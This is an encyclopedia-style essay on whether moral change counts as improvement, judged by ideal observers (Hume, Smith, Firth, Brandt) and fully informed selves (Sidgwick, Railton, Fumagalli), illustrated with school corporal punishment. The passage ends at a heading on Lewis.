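# Judging moral change by the verdicts of ideal observers and fully informed people

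## Moral change, moral improvement and the idealized judge

In moral philosophy, an idealized judge is a hypothetical person or group whose verdict serves as a standard for actions, desires or values. The judge is better placed than actual people, for example by having more information, a more vivid imagination, a calmer temper or no personal stake. David Hume and Adam Smith used the approval of suitably placed spectators as such a standard in the eighteenth century, and later philosophers developed several rival versions. Philosophers can use the idea to distinguish moral improvement from mere moral change. When a society comes to condemn what it once approved, a defender of the new view can claim that an informed and impartial observer would agree with it, or that the earlier generation would have agreed had it known more.

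If most adults in a society approve of teachers beating pupils who misbehave, and two generations later most condemn it, the society's values have changed. The question is whether they have changed for the better.

### Why a change of values needs a standard

The shift could have had many causes. Parents may have read about harm to children. The government may have banned beating to please foreign donors, and opinion may have followed the law. Teachers may have grown afraid of lawsuits, or the people who defended caning may have died. None of these histories shows that the new view is better. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, say that any claim of moral progress has a descriptive element, that a change has occurred, and a normative element, that the change led to a morally better state of affairs. A survey can establish the descriptive element but not the normative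 one, because a survey of the new generation shows only that people who hold the new values approve of them, which would be true whatever the values were.

An unflattering cause also doesn't show that a change was bad. Homicide rates in Europe fell roughly fiftyfold over five and a half centuries, and on one account the chief causes were stronger states and growing markets, while better moral motives played no part at first. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire, and some historians suspect that he wanted taxes and soldiers. Buchanan and Powell count both changes as improvements from a moral point of view, but they reserve moral progress in its fullest sense for changes that result from people's moral capacities or improve them. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues call this a narrow conception in *Moral progress* (2021), and contrast it with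 a broad one that counts any morally desirable change. Both conceptions assume that there is some way to tell which changes are desirable.

On what the philosopher Dale Jamieson calls the "naïve conception", progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* explains that this definition works only for someone who already has a fixed principle of right action or a settled list of virtues. Possible principles include total happiness and Peter Singer's proposal that morality advances as the circle of beings who matter grows wider, but people who reject a principle will reject the verdicts that follow from it. Others start from cases of progress that almost everyone accepts, such as the abolition of slavery. Sauer and colleagues report the objection that this strategy takes the present status quo for granted, and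 Jamieson concedes that his own list of clear cases may reflect the liberal culture of his time. Some serious writers also think that morality has declined in recent history. Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, argued that the Enlightenment left Western societies morally incoherent.

Philosophers who appeal to an idealized judge try to avoid a standard of moral improvement that already assumes which values are better. They describe who would be well placed to decide between the old values and the new, and leave the verdict to that judge.

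### The general test

The test has a simple form:

> A change from values V1 to values V2 is an improvement if a judge J, under conditions C, would favour V2 over V1.

If J, the hypothetical idealized judge, would favour the earlier values, V1, the change was a decline, and if J would be indifferent, it was neutral. The test compares only two sets of values, so it requires no picture of a perfect final morality. This fits Buchanan and Powell's view of moral progress as improvement on the status quo, not measured against an endpoint.

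A full version of the test must specify whom to idealize, what to add to or remove from that person, and what to ask. The judge may be nobody in particular, like Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who is informed, impartial and without a personal stake. It may be an ideal advisor, a fully informed version of the person whose values are in question. It may also be a group, as in Philip Kitcher's imagined conversation among everyone a practice affects, held under full information and mutual sympathy. The choice can alter the verdict. A headmaster's ideal advisor starts from the headmaster's own concerns, which may include order in the classroom, while Kitcher's conversation includes the pupils.

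The idealizing conditions are what the theorist adds to or removes from the judge. Typical additions are vivid imagination and full information, which means knowledge of every non-moral fact that could affect the verdict, usually including what the options would be like to live through. Typical subtractions are anger, bias and self-interest. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, notes that a common minimum is for the observer to know everything relevant to the case, though many theorists ask for omniscience. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, points out that nobody can define the conditions as those under which people get moral questions right, because the test would then be circular. This is why full information includes only non-moral facts. Kawall's own formulation comes close to this circularity because it calls for a virtuous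 observer. He accepts that it needs an independent account of the virtues, since the verdict on the school would be worthless if "virtuous" already meant "opposed to hitting children".

The verdict also depends on what the judge is asked. One can ask whether J approves of a particular act, which of two moral codes J ranks higher, or what J would advise an actual person to want, and the answers can diverge. J might disapprove of every beating and still hesitate to rank the new code above the old one if schools that gave up the cane turned to public humiliation or expelled difficult pupils at twelve. J might also rank the code without beating higher but advise a teacher with ninety pupils and no training in other methods to change her practice gradually. The ranking of codes best fits a question about changes in a society's values, although many philosophers state their theories in terms of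 acts or of one person's good.

### Does the verdict make the change an improvement?

The test pairs a verdict with an improvement but does not settle which explains the other. Plato raised the same problem about piety in *Euthyphro*. Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder. The father had bound a labourer who had killed a servant and thrown him into a ditch, where the labourer died before instructions came from Athens. Euthyphro is sure that the prosecution is pious. Socrates asks him for a standard by which to judge any action, and observes that people settle disputes about number, size and weight by counting, measuring and weighing, but have no similar method for disputes about the just and the unjust.

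Euthyphro proposes that the pious is what is dear to the gods. Socrates replies that the gods quarrel, so the same act might please Zeus and offend Cronos, and the two men amend the definition to what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro says that they love it because it is pious. But a thing is god-loved only because the gods love it, so being pious and being god-loved must be different properties. Euthyphro has therefore named something that is true of piety without saying what piety is. Berker's seminar handout *Applications in the Philosophy of Religion* (2013) puts the point in modern terms by noting that one may accept that, necessarily, a thing is pious if and only if the gods love it, and still have to ask which fact explains the other.

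The same question, asked about the judge instead of the gods, gives two readings of the test. On the constitutive reading, a change is an improvement because an idealized judge would favour it. Kawall describes ideal observer theories this way, as holding that the observer's approval makes acts right rather than identifying acts that were already right. On the evidential reading, the judge's verdict is good evidence of an improvement that does not depend on the verdict, much as a sober witness's report is evidence of what happened in the street. This reading suits moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks and that moral progress consists in discovering them.

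On the evidential reading, an informed and impartial judge could favour beating and be mistaken, since even good witnesses are sometimes wrong. On the constitutive reading, such a judge could not be mistaken, provided that the theorist has chosen the right conditions. Defenders of the evidential reading therefore have to explain why information and calm would help a judge detect improvement, while defenders of the constitutive reading have to explain why this judge's attitudes, rather than another's, should settle what improvement is.

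Socrates' argument does not by itself refute the constitutive reading. It depends on Euthyphro's concession that the gods love the pious because it is pious, and a defender of the constitutive reading need not concede that the judge favours the new attitude to beating because it is better. She can say that the judge favours it because of the child's pain and the effects of beating on conduct. Those are non-moral facts, and on her view the new attitude is better only because of the judge's response to them. Readers who think the pain would condemn the practice even if the judge did not mind it will find this unconvincing. Ben-Moshe, who defends a constitutive view built on Smith, acknowledges that his argument does not conclusively rule out the realist alternative.

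The test can be read as a claim about what moral words mean or as a standard for which moral judgments are correct. On Ben-Moshe's account, Firth made the claim about meaning. He held that to ascribe an ethical property to something is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Richard Brandt used a similar figure mainly to provide a standard of correctness. The claim about meaning is harder to defend. A parent who says that schools are better without the cane does not seem to be talking about a hypothetical observer, and she can ask without contradicting herself whether what such an observer favours really is better. G. E. Moore's Open Question Argument relies on questions like hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* uses that argument to illustrate that the relation between two concepts may differ from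 the relation between the facts. For example, people spoke of water for thousands of years without the concept of H2O, although water was H2O all along. So the test could give the correct standard for "better" even if no ordinary speaker has ever had an idealized judge in mind.

### Beating schoolchildren, and a contrasting case

The school example describes a practice that is still common. According to WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026), studies have found that more than 70% of pupils in Africa and Central America experience corporal punishment at school at some point, and that more than 60% in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean and South-East Asia regions had experienced it within the past year. WHO adds that many people still believe it is necessary after the law forbids it, so a ban does not show that values have changed. Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to values.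 Cristina Bicchieri, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her research, treats physical punishment in many places as a social norm, which people follow chiefly because they think others expect it, and sometimes without privately valuing it. Comparing V1 with V2 therefore requires first finding out what people actually valued.

The two generations disagree partly about a factual question, whether beating improves conduct. The usual rationale is deterrence, but the article *When Parent–Teacher Collaboration Turns Violent*, on corporal punishment in American schools, describes the supporting research as limited and controversial. Visser, van der Put and Assink (2022), in *The Association between School Corporal Punishment and Child Developmental Outcomes*, pooled the existing studies in three meta-analyses. Across 21 studies with 67,400 participants, school corporal punishment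 correlated with more externalizing behaviour, such as aggression (r = 0.27). It also correlated with more internalizing behaviour, such as anxiety, across 14 studies (r = 0.16), and with lower school performance across 20 studies.

These associations are modest (a correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variation), and they do not prove causation, since teachers may beat badly behaved pupils more often. The review *Disciplinary behaviour management strategies in schools* found that evidence on the effects of school discipline in general was scarce and of low quality. WHO states more definitely that corporal punishment increases behavioural problems over time and has no positive outcomes. Little evidence therefore supports the belief that beating improves conduct. The size of the harm is less certain, though an idealized judge would by definition know the answer.

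Another part is imaginative. WHO lists the pain, sadness, fear, anger, shame and guilt that children go through. An adult can accept the whole list and still not grasp what it is like to be nine years old and waiting outside the office, or to be beaten by the person whose job is to encourage you. This is why theorists require vivid imagination as well as information. Having lived through it is apparently not enough, since WHO names a parent's own childhood experience of corporal punishment as a prominent risk factor for its use in the family. Memory may soften the experience, or people may come to regard it as normal.

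Even if everyone knew the effects of beating and could imagine them accurately, they might still disagree about it. WHO says that corporal punishment violates children's rights to physical integrity and dignity, and someone who believes this would condemn beating even if it did make pupils behave. A traditionalist may hold that a child who has done wrong deserves to suffer, whether or not the suffering improves anyone. Another may give great weight to a teacher's authority and little to a few minutes of pain. More facts about outcomes would not obviously change any of these people's minds. If idealized judges would still agree, the test gives a verdict on the whole change. Otherwise, it corrects each side's mistakes of fact and imagination but leaves the rest of the disagreement open.

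Not every change of values needs to be judged better or worse. Suppose the same society also lets its formal hospitality lapse. Hosts once owed any visitor a prepared meal and set courtesies, and people thought badly of a household that fell short. Now friends drop in and help themselves from the fridge. The change has removed some warmth and ceremony, along with a good deal of work. In a passage that Ben-Moshe discusses, Smith says that a nation's style of manners is commonly the one that best suits its situation, though local custom cannot justify large departures from what is proper in general. An informed and impartial judge might well be indifferent between the two codes of hospitality.

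That appearance could be wrong. Sauer and colleagues count the removal of needless moral constraints as a kind of progress, so the decline of the old rules was an improvement if they mostly wore out the women who did the cooking, but a loss if poor travellers depended on them for food and shelter. If no such fact turns up and a version of the test still ranks one code above the other, we would have reason to suspect that its author built a personal preference into the judge.

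## The impartial observer: Hume, Smith and Firth

One way to keep an author's preferences from shaping the judge is to make the judge no one in particular. Hume and Smith noticed that people share one another's feelings unevenly, and each described a standpoint from which a person could correct for this. In the mid-twentieth century, Roderick Firth used such a standpoint to define moral terms, but his observer was much less like an actual person.

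### Correcting partial sympathy

Hume and Smith used "sympathy" to mean roughly what people now call empathy. Harman explains in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator* (1986) that, for Hume, thinking of someone as in pain means having a painful feeling oneself, attached to one's image of that person. An onlooker with nothing at stake therefore likes actions that tend to make people happy. But the feeling weakens with distance and varies with how vividly a person imagines. A woman who lives beside the school and hears the crying may judge the headmaster more harshly than her cousin fifty miles away.

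Hume thought that people could hardly discuss character if each spoke only from his own position. In a passage of *A Treatise of Human Nature* quoted in Campbell's *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018), he writes that we "fix on some steady and general points of view" and place ourselves there in thought, wherever we happen to be. On Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's reading, a judge who takes this general point of view considers only the "narrow circle" of people around the person judged, and asks how a character of that kind tends to affect them rather than how it actually affected everyone. The headmaster's judge would ask what severity usually does to pupils, staff and parents, and would not count one boy who happened to thrive on it in its favour.

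Smith thought that Hume had misdescribed sympathy. A man who is distraught over a scratched knee makes his feelings plain, but we still don't sympathize with him, because we would not be distraught in his place. Smith's spectator imagines being in the other person's situation, compares the reaction he would have with the one he sees, and approves if they match. He may share a teacher's annoyance at an insolent boy but not the fury that leads the teacher to beat him. As Ben-Moshe points out, Smith later asks the spectator to imagine being the other person in that situation, which is harder than imagining himself there. An adult who imagines himself being beaten will imagine reacting with an adult's composure, so to judge the boy's reaction he has to imagine being a nine-year-old.

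Smith also explains where the impartial spectator comes from. People learn to see their conduct through the eyes of those around them, then discover that some of those onlookers are ignorant or have something to gain. Since people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, they imagine a better onlooker, "a third person, who has no particular connexion with either" side. From this onlooker's viewpoint, a person sees that he is only one among many and that his interests count for no more than anyone else's.

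The two spectators need not agree about caning. Harman argues that Hume's theory leads towards utilitarianism, the view that the best acts or rules are those that produce the most happiness, because its spectator responds to the pleasures and pains that a kind of act typically causes. Smith's spectator asks whether he can enter into the feelings of the people involved, rather than adding up pleasures and pains, and he admires self-control.

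Scholars disagree about whether Hume or Smith held an ideal observer theory in the modern sense. Kawall, in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, counts them at least as precursors. Sayre-McCord argues that Hume had reason to reject an ideal observer, because people cannot anticipate an all-knowing being's reactions and so could not use those reactions as a common standard. Campbell replies that this takes too narrow a view of the theory, since Hume's standpoint is idealized even if it is not fully ideal. Ben-Moshe calls both accounts "modest" ideal observer theories, because they go beyond any individual's viewpoint but stay within a human one. The disagreement is mostly about how much idealization the label requires. Unlike Firth, neither Hume nor Smith required the observer to be omniscient.

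### Firth's definition

Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, gave his claim about the meaning of moral words this form, where P is a moral property such as being wrong:

> "x is P" means that any ideal observer would react to x in way R under conditions C.

The definition is dispositional, meaning it concerns how an observer would react and does not require that one exist. Harman compares theories of this type with an account of colour on which a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in good light. A red object may look orange in yellow light but is still red. The comparison is imperfect because a moral observer need not see the act and can judge it from a full description.

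It also brings a technical problem. Suppose a red object would turn green whenever someone put it in good light. It would then be green all along, according to the definition. Similarly, a wrong act might do so much good as an example in impartial spectators' discussions that they would approve of it. Harman suggests that the spectators should judge the act as it actually was and ignore any effects of their considering it, though he suspects that other versions of the problem would remain.

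Firth's analysis is also absolutist, in that "wrong" means the same thing whoever says it. If "caning is wrong" meant "I disapprove of caning", a grandfather who denied it and a granddaughter who asserted it would each be reporting their own attitude, and both could be right. On Firth's analysis they make opposite claims about the same observer, so at most one can be right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on this ground.

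Firth gave his observer six traits and said that any plausible description of such a being would be "a partial description of God". To see what each trait excludes, suppose a headmaster has caned a twelve-year-old for insolence and is sure he was right to do it.

The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. He knows whether the caning improved the boy's conduct, how it affected him over the next thirty years, and how the school would have fared without it. He therefore can't approve of it because of a false belief about deterrence. His knowledge doesn't include whether caning is wrong, since "wrong" would then appear in its own definition. Giving him only the relevant facts would risk a similar circle, because choosing them can depend on a moral view. Someone who thinks that only discipline matters might leave out the boy's humiliation.

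He is also omnipercipient: he can imagine all these facts as vividly as if he were perceiving them. In a passage that Campbell quotes, Firth observes that people sometimes disqualify themselves as judges because they cannot visualize the facts. He adds that our failure to treat strangers like brothers may largely reflect how dimly we imagine their joys and sorrows. The headmaster may know that the boy was afraid but have only a faint idea of the fear. The observer imagines that fear vividly, but he imagines just as vividly what it is like to teach a class that will not listen, or to be the quiet pupil whom the insolent boy torments.

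The next two traits remove partiality. A disinterested observer takes no interest in a person or group merely for being that particular one, so he does not care about this school's reputation or this headmaster's job. A dispassionate observer has no emotions directed at particular people in this way, such as jealousy, personal hatred or self-love, so he feels neither the headmaster's anger at this boy nor the mother's love for him.

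A consistent observer reacts the same way whenever he considers the same act. This excludes verdicts that depend on mood, like that of the headmaster, who would have laughed at the boy's remark on a Friday. Consistency adds little to the other traits, since someone who knows everything and has no personal feelings has few reasons to waver.

In other respects the observer is a normal human being, so he has human feelings about what he knows. A being with all the other traits but not this one might know everything about the boy's pain and not mind it. Whether calling the observer "normal" assumes a moral view is a separate dispute about which conditions to choose.

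By this point the headmaster has lost every defence that depended on ignorance, lack of imagination, self-interest or temper, but he may still argue that an insolent child deserves to suffer. The first five traits don't rule out that attitude, so the verdict depends on how normal human beings would feel about deserved suffering once they knew and imagined everything. Firth's theory requires them all to feel the same way, and critics doubt that they would.

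### Brandt and the qualified attitude method

Richard Brandt, a sympathetic critic, listed the theory's merits in an exchange with Firth in the mid-1950s. Several of them concern changes of mind. The theory explains why people discard their earlier opinions when they trace them to self-interest, inconsistency or lack of information. It also explains how two people can agree about the nature of an act and still disagree about whether it is right, and why a person's moral judgement does not always match his likes and dislikes. A retired teacher, for example, can sincerely say that caning was wrong and still feel some warmth towards it.

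Brandt objected to requiring the observer to know everything. According to Campbell, he proposed a non-circular way to define a "relevantly informed" observer instead. One such definition counts a fact as relevant if awareness of it would change the observer's reaction. This makes the number of bricks in the school wall irrelevant without anyone having to make a moral decision. Brandt also defended a relativist version of the theory, which allows qualified observers to differ.

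In his textbook *Ethical Theory* (1959), Brandt developed these ideas into what he called the qualified attitude method. It starts from people's actual attitudes and counts only those that are impartial and informed, do not come from an abnormal state of mind, and fit into a consistent and general set of principles. Someone applying the method to the older generation would set aside approval from parents who believed that caning works, from teachers who feared for their authority, and from anyone answering in a rage, and then check whether any approval was left.

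Brandt (1963), in *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language*, moved further from Firth. He argued that moral philosophers could ask, without first analysing ordinary moral words, what a person would prefer in a normal frame of mind, with all available relevant knowledge vividly before him and no mistakes of logic. For social rules, he asked more narrowly which rules such a person would want written into people's consciences if he also had a normal degree of concern for others. This question is well suited to judging a change of values because it compares moral codes instead of single acts. It also allows the act a person rationally prefers to conflict with the rule he would support. For example, an exhausted teacher might rationally prefer to strike a pupil today and still have to support a rule against it.

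### Would a dispassionate observer react at all?

The "normal degree of altruism" in Brandt's lecture adds something that Firth had deliberately left out of his observer. Firth considered including love and compassion but decided against it. He granted that a loving person may be a better person, but did not accept that this makes someone a better judge. He thought love improves judgement only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that come with it, and the observer already has those.

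Critics reply that knowledge and impartiality do not make anyone care. A tax computer, for example, can hold plenty of information and treat everyone alike without caring about anyone. Harman complains that twentieth-century writers neglected the question of why an impartial spectator would care what anyone does. In the eighteenth century, Francis Hutcheson, Smith's teacher, had answered it by appealing to an innate liking for other people's happiness, and Hume by appealing to sympathy.

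Part of this dispute depends on what "dispassionate" means. If it means having no emotions at all, the observer has little to react with. He can still pity a child in pain if the word excludes only emotions directed at particular people, provided he would pity any child in the same pain. This second meaning makes Firth's position coherent. It also means that the observer's pity comes entirely from his being "otherwise normal", which is the least discussed of the six traits but then produces most of the verdict.

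Jonathan Harrison raised fourteen concerns about the theory in 1956 and suggested defining ideal reactions instead of ideal observers. Accounts differ on whether he thought the observer should be dispassionate. According to Campbell, Harrison rejected the dispassionate condition and preferred Smith's spectator, whose sympathy arouses passion. Nancy Rankin's *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (2010) attributes the condition to Harrison and argues against it. Rankin holds that an ideal moral reaction must come from a passionate being, because passion supplies a motive to act and keeps moral decisions within human reach. But neither reason shows that passion improves the verdict, and Firth could accept both as facts about the people who have to act on that verdict.

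Campbell makes the largest change. His observer is properly informed, rational and benevolent, where benevolence means caring impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. The observer is otherwise "minimal", with only the psychology those traits require, so "normal" human reactions no longer affect the verdict. Philosophers had often assumed that the ideal observer was benevolent, but Campbell found almost no one who had argued for it. R. M. Hare, for example, described the observer as benevolent and cited only Firth, who had said the opposite.

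This observer certainly reacts, and his reaction to caning is easier to predict. He would weigh its effects on the welfare of everyone concerned and give no weight to the idea that the boy deserved it. Harrison had objected in 1971 that building character traits into the observer makes the theory circular. Campbell's definition of benevolence contains no moral words, so his theory is not strictly circular. But the definition settles in advance the disagreement that Firth's traits left open. The headmaster who believes in desert will say that he lost the argument because of a definition. Campbell accepts that his theory leads to a form of utilitarianism whose conclusions many people reject.

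### How an ordinary person could know the verdict

An all-knowing observer may seem useless to people with limited knowledge. Donna Haraway dismissed such perspectives as a "god-trick", and Linda Zagzebski doubted that anyone can imagine being omniscient, let alone imagine how they would then respond. Kawall answers that people need to predict the observer's reactions, not share his point of view. A zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Firth was also describing what makes moral judgements true, and never told anyone to deliberate by pretending to be the observer. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child acts rightly if an ideal observer would approve, whether or not he thinks about observers.

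People can therefore use ordinary methods, such as collecting information and talking to others, who often notice biases that people cannot see in themselves. They can also study moral exemplars. Kawall's example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. She knew a great deal about poverty and took suffering seriously, so her commitments are good evidence of what a virtuous and better-informed observer would approve of.

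Kawall sees no support for the sceptic's suspicion that an omniscient observer's verdicts would depend on unexpected facts, such as whether the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri makes a white lie wrong. He replies that good and knowledgeable people don't become interested in such facts as they learn more. Some ordinary facts, such as a skilled liar's motives or an act's remote effects, will stay hidden, and people will then get the verdict wrong, as they would on any moral theory. Kawall asks only that they be reliable in typical cases, since few philosophers now think that knowledge requires certainty. He adds that Hume's general point of view is not much easier to reach, because people would still have to discover a person's real motives and decide how far the narrow circle extends.

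These replies work better for everyday choices than for changes in a whole society's values. In a country where every admired teacher canes, someone looking for exemplars will find people who cane. The advice to talk to others is more promising there, if the others include pupils. Ben-Moshe also doubts some of Kawall's solutions, and prefers a spectator whom people can construct from their own experience of judging and being judged.

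Kawall's distinction between right and justified acts is useful for judging the past. An act is justified if it was appropriate given what the person could have known. A village teacher in 1900 who caned pupils reluctantly, on the best advice of her day, may have been justified even if an ideal observer would condemn what she did. In his reverse case, a lunatic tries to poison a village's water with fluoride but happens to add the right dose, which gives everyone stronger teeth. He did the right thing but deserves no credit. The government that banned beating to please foreign donors may also have done the right thing without deserving credit for it.

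### Condemning a whole society

The strongest argument for the impartial observer is that the theory allows an entire society to be morally mistaken. If right and wrong depended on people's actual reactions, a practice that everyone approved of could not be wrong, and reformers would be mistaken until they had changed people's minds. If right and wrong depend on the reactions of an informed and impartial observer, a practice can be wrong even if everyone approves of it. In the same way, a town lit only by yellow lamps can be wrong about the colour of all its red doors. The theory also needs no moral facts beyond reactions. As Kawall puts it, the theory offers a kind of objectivity without the "queer" facts of moral realism, which seem unlike anything else in nature.

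Ben-Moshe uses Smith to show how this could work in practice. He distinguishes two stages in the development of an impartial spectator. In the first, the spectator knows the facts and applies his own society's standards fairly. In a school that canes pupils, he makes sure that the right boy is punished with the usual number of strokes, and that the mayor's son gets no fewer. In the second, he judges the standards themselves by dropping an arbitrary limit on whose interests count. A fair-minded slaveholder might weigh the interests of "all concerned" but have only other slaveholders in mind. In one version of Smith's text, the spectator is "the representative of mankind", so he has to consider how slavery looks to the slave and how caning looks to the child.

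Critics can reply that a rule about who counts is already a moral rule. Ben-Moshe answers that the spectator stands for any person, so limiting it to one group would need a reason that impartiality does not supply. This answer is persuasive for slaves and schoolchildren, whom only custom had excluded, but it is less clear where to stop including others. Smith's spectator represents human beings and Campbell's observer cares about every conscious creature, so they might give different verdicts on a society that stopped beating children but still beat donkeys.

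## The fully informed self: Sidgwick, Railton and Lewis

Firth's observer has no stake in anyone's life, so the headmaster may wonder why he should care what it thinks. Other philosophers ask what the headmaster himself would want if he were better informed. Most of them were defining what is good for a person, not what is morally right. Their answer still matters for judging moral change, because the claim that people live better under new values depends on an account of what makes a life better.

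### What a person would want if she knew more

On the simplest account of this kind, a thing is good for a person if she desires it. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher who published *The Methods of Ethics* in 1874 and kept revising it, saw two problems with this. People desire things that disappoint them once they get them, and things they know are bad for them. A man may drink champagne that he knows will make him ill, or take revenge when he knows that his real interest lies in reconciliation. The drinker foresees the illness but does not feel it in advance, so the thought of it has too little effect on what he wants.

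Sidgwick therefore considered a definition that adds both knowledge and imagination. A man's future good on the whole is what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Firth later gave his observer similar powers, but Sidgwick gives them to the man himself, who keeps his own concerns. Sidgwick pointed out that this definition contains no judgement of value, since it mentions only what the man would in fact desire. He did not adopt it, because he thought that common sense treats a person's good as something he has reason to aim at. His final formula therefore refers to what the person would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. Many later writers preferred the definition Sidgwick did not adopt, because they wanted to explain value by psychological facts.

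In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. A rational plan must first satisfy simple principles of choice, such as preferring a plan that achieves all the aims of another and more. Several plans will usually pass, and the best of them for a person is the one she would choose with "deliberative rationality", after careful reflection on all the relevant facts and on what it would be like to carry out each plan. Rawls did not restrict what she might choose. He imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If that is the man's nature and nobody can change it, Rawls accepts that a good life for him will centre on counting grass.

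The economist John Harsanyi proposed a similar idea for public policy. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which she shows in her choices, from her true preferences. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) quotes his definition of true preferences as those she would have if she "had all the relevant factual information" and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. A teacher who enjoys beating pupils might still enjoy it if he knew everything, but Harsanyi would give that enjoyment no weight. Excluding it requires a moral judgement of the kind that Sidgwick's first definition avoided. Others reply that what is good for a person is a separate question from what is morally acceptable.

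### Why the informed self has to give advice

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how defenders of the definition add conditions to fix its problems. A person may want a strong drug because she does not know its long-term effects, so the definition must refer to what she would want if she were informed. Information will not help someone who cannot understand it, so defenders add the ability to understand. To choose between two films, she also needs to know how each would affect her, and perhaps she could learn this only by watching them. Finally, she must be rational enough to connect what she has learned with what she already wants.

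By this stage, the changes that make her a better judge have also changed what would be good for her. Information is the clearest case, because someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn and so does not want to learn. If a teacher's good were whatever her fully informed self wanted for itself, a course on keeping order without a cane would do her no good, even though she has ninety pupils and knows no other way to quiet them. Shemmer describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. The informed self wants a hard mathematical problem, but we learn very little from that about what would make the labourer's life go well. Harman's colour-changing object illustrated a similar fault.

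Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids the fault by asking the informed self for advice. He starts with an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ found himself in A's actual condition. A+ needs no more information himself, but he knows he would need it in A's place. The teacher's ideal advisor would therefore want her to want the course.

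Railton illustrates this with Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He is dehydrated but, like many tourists, cannot tell from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this. He also knows that plenty of clear fluids would soon help, that feeling better would ease the homesickness, and exactly how unappealing Lonnie would find the fluids. Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place, so on Railton's account they are good for Lonnie, even though Lonnie desires milk.

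According to Railton, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus recommends them. Lonnie-Plus bases his advice on those facts. Railton compares this to a judgement about radioactive decay. An ideally informed person might put the chance of a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium at one in five, but the chance is one in five because of the laws of physics, not because of the judgement. This places Railton closer to the evidential reading than to the constitutive one, though not squarely within it. Lonnie's dehydration bears on his good and his hair colour does not, but the definition separates these facts only by whether Lonnie-Plus would take them into account.

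If interests are facts of this sort, they can affect people who know nothing about them. Tad, another traveller in the same state, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. In a longer version of the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then sees a 7-Up sign in a shop window and buys a lukewarm bottle, then several more. By the next morning he feels much better. After a few such trips he wants clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never learn why they work. Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism, and argues that humans could not have lasted long without something like it. He adds that it is unreliable, because people can live their whole lives without noticing some of their most basic interests, and a culture can teach them to want things that are bad for them.

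Shemmer objects to the advisor version that wanting something for another person is not the same as wanting what is good for him. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that wish reflects John's goals, not the neighbour's good. Similarly, an informed self who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might just want the actual self to suffer. Defenders could require the advisor to be benevolent, but that would make their definition of well-being circular, because being benevolent means aiming at another's well-being.

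Railton's wording provides part of an answer. Lonnie-Plus considers what he would want if he were in Lonnie's position, so ordinary concern for himself can take the place of benevolence. This helps less when becoming informed has changed the advisor's commitments. In another of Shemmer's cases, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and then wants the actual self to convert too. The actual self could reasonably refuse. Shemmer suggests that the advisor should give only advice that he could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. But he argues that even this version conflicts with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

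### How much information is enough?

Critics such as Connie Rosati and David Sobel doubt that one mind could take in every life open to a person. Fumagalli agrees that a demand for complete information is untenable, but thinks a more modest theory survives. On what he calls the actual version, people are well off to the extent that they satisfy whatever preferences they happen to have. The ideal version counts only the preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends an informed version, which counts the preferences people can form from accurate information and considered judgement about their options.

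Those preferences must also be fairly consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, for example, should not prefer milk to tea. Fumagalli allows the required degree of information and consistency to vary with the person and the choice. On this view, Lonnie would have to learn that he is dehydrated and that milk will make it worse, but not what every other life open to him would be like.

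Fumagalli replies to five objections from economists and philosophers of science. Critics claim that the theory assumes a rational agent hidden inside each muddled person, that nobody can reconstruct what such an agent would prefer, that the theory relies on doubtful value judgements, that its central concept is ambiguous, and that scientists could replace that concept with another. He concludes that these objections cast doubt on the actual and ideal versions of the theory but do not undermine the informed version. He does not claim that the informed version is the only plausible theory of welfare, and he deals mainly with the welfare of individuals, not of whole societies.

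The objection about value judgements is the most serious of the five for anyone judging a change of values. Suppose a father who approves of caning has read an accurate summary of the research but has never seen a child caned. Whether his preference counts as informed depends on how much he has to know, and the two sides of the dispute will disagree about that. Requiring complete information would settle the disagreement, but no actual person could meet that requirement. A modest requirement therefore works better as a guide to whose opinion to trust than as a definition of what is good for someone.

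### Lewis on wanting to want

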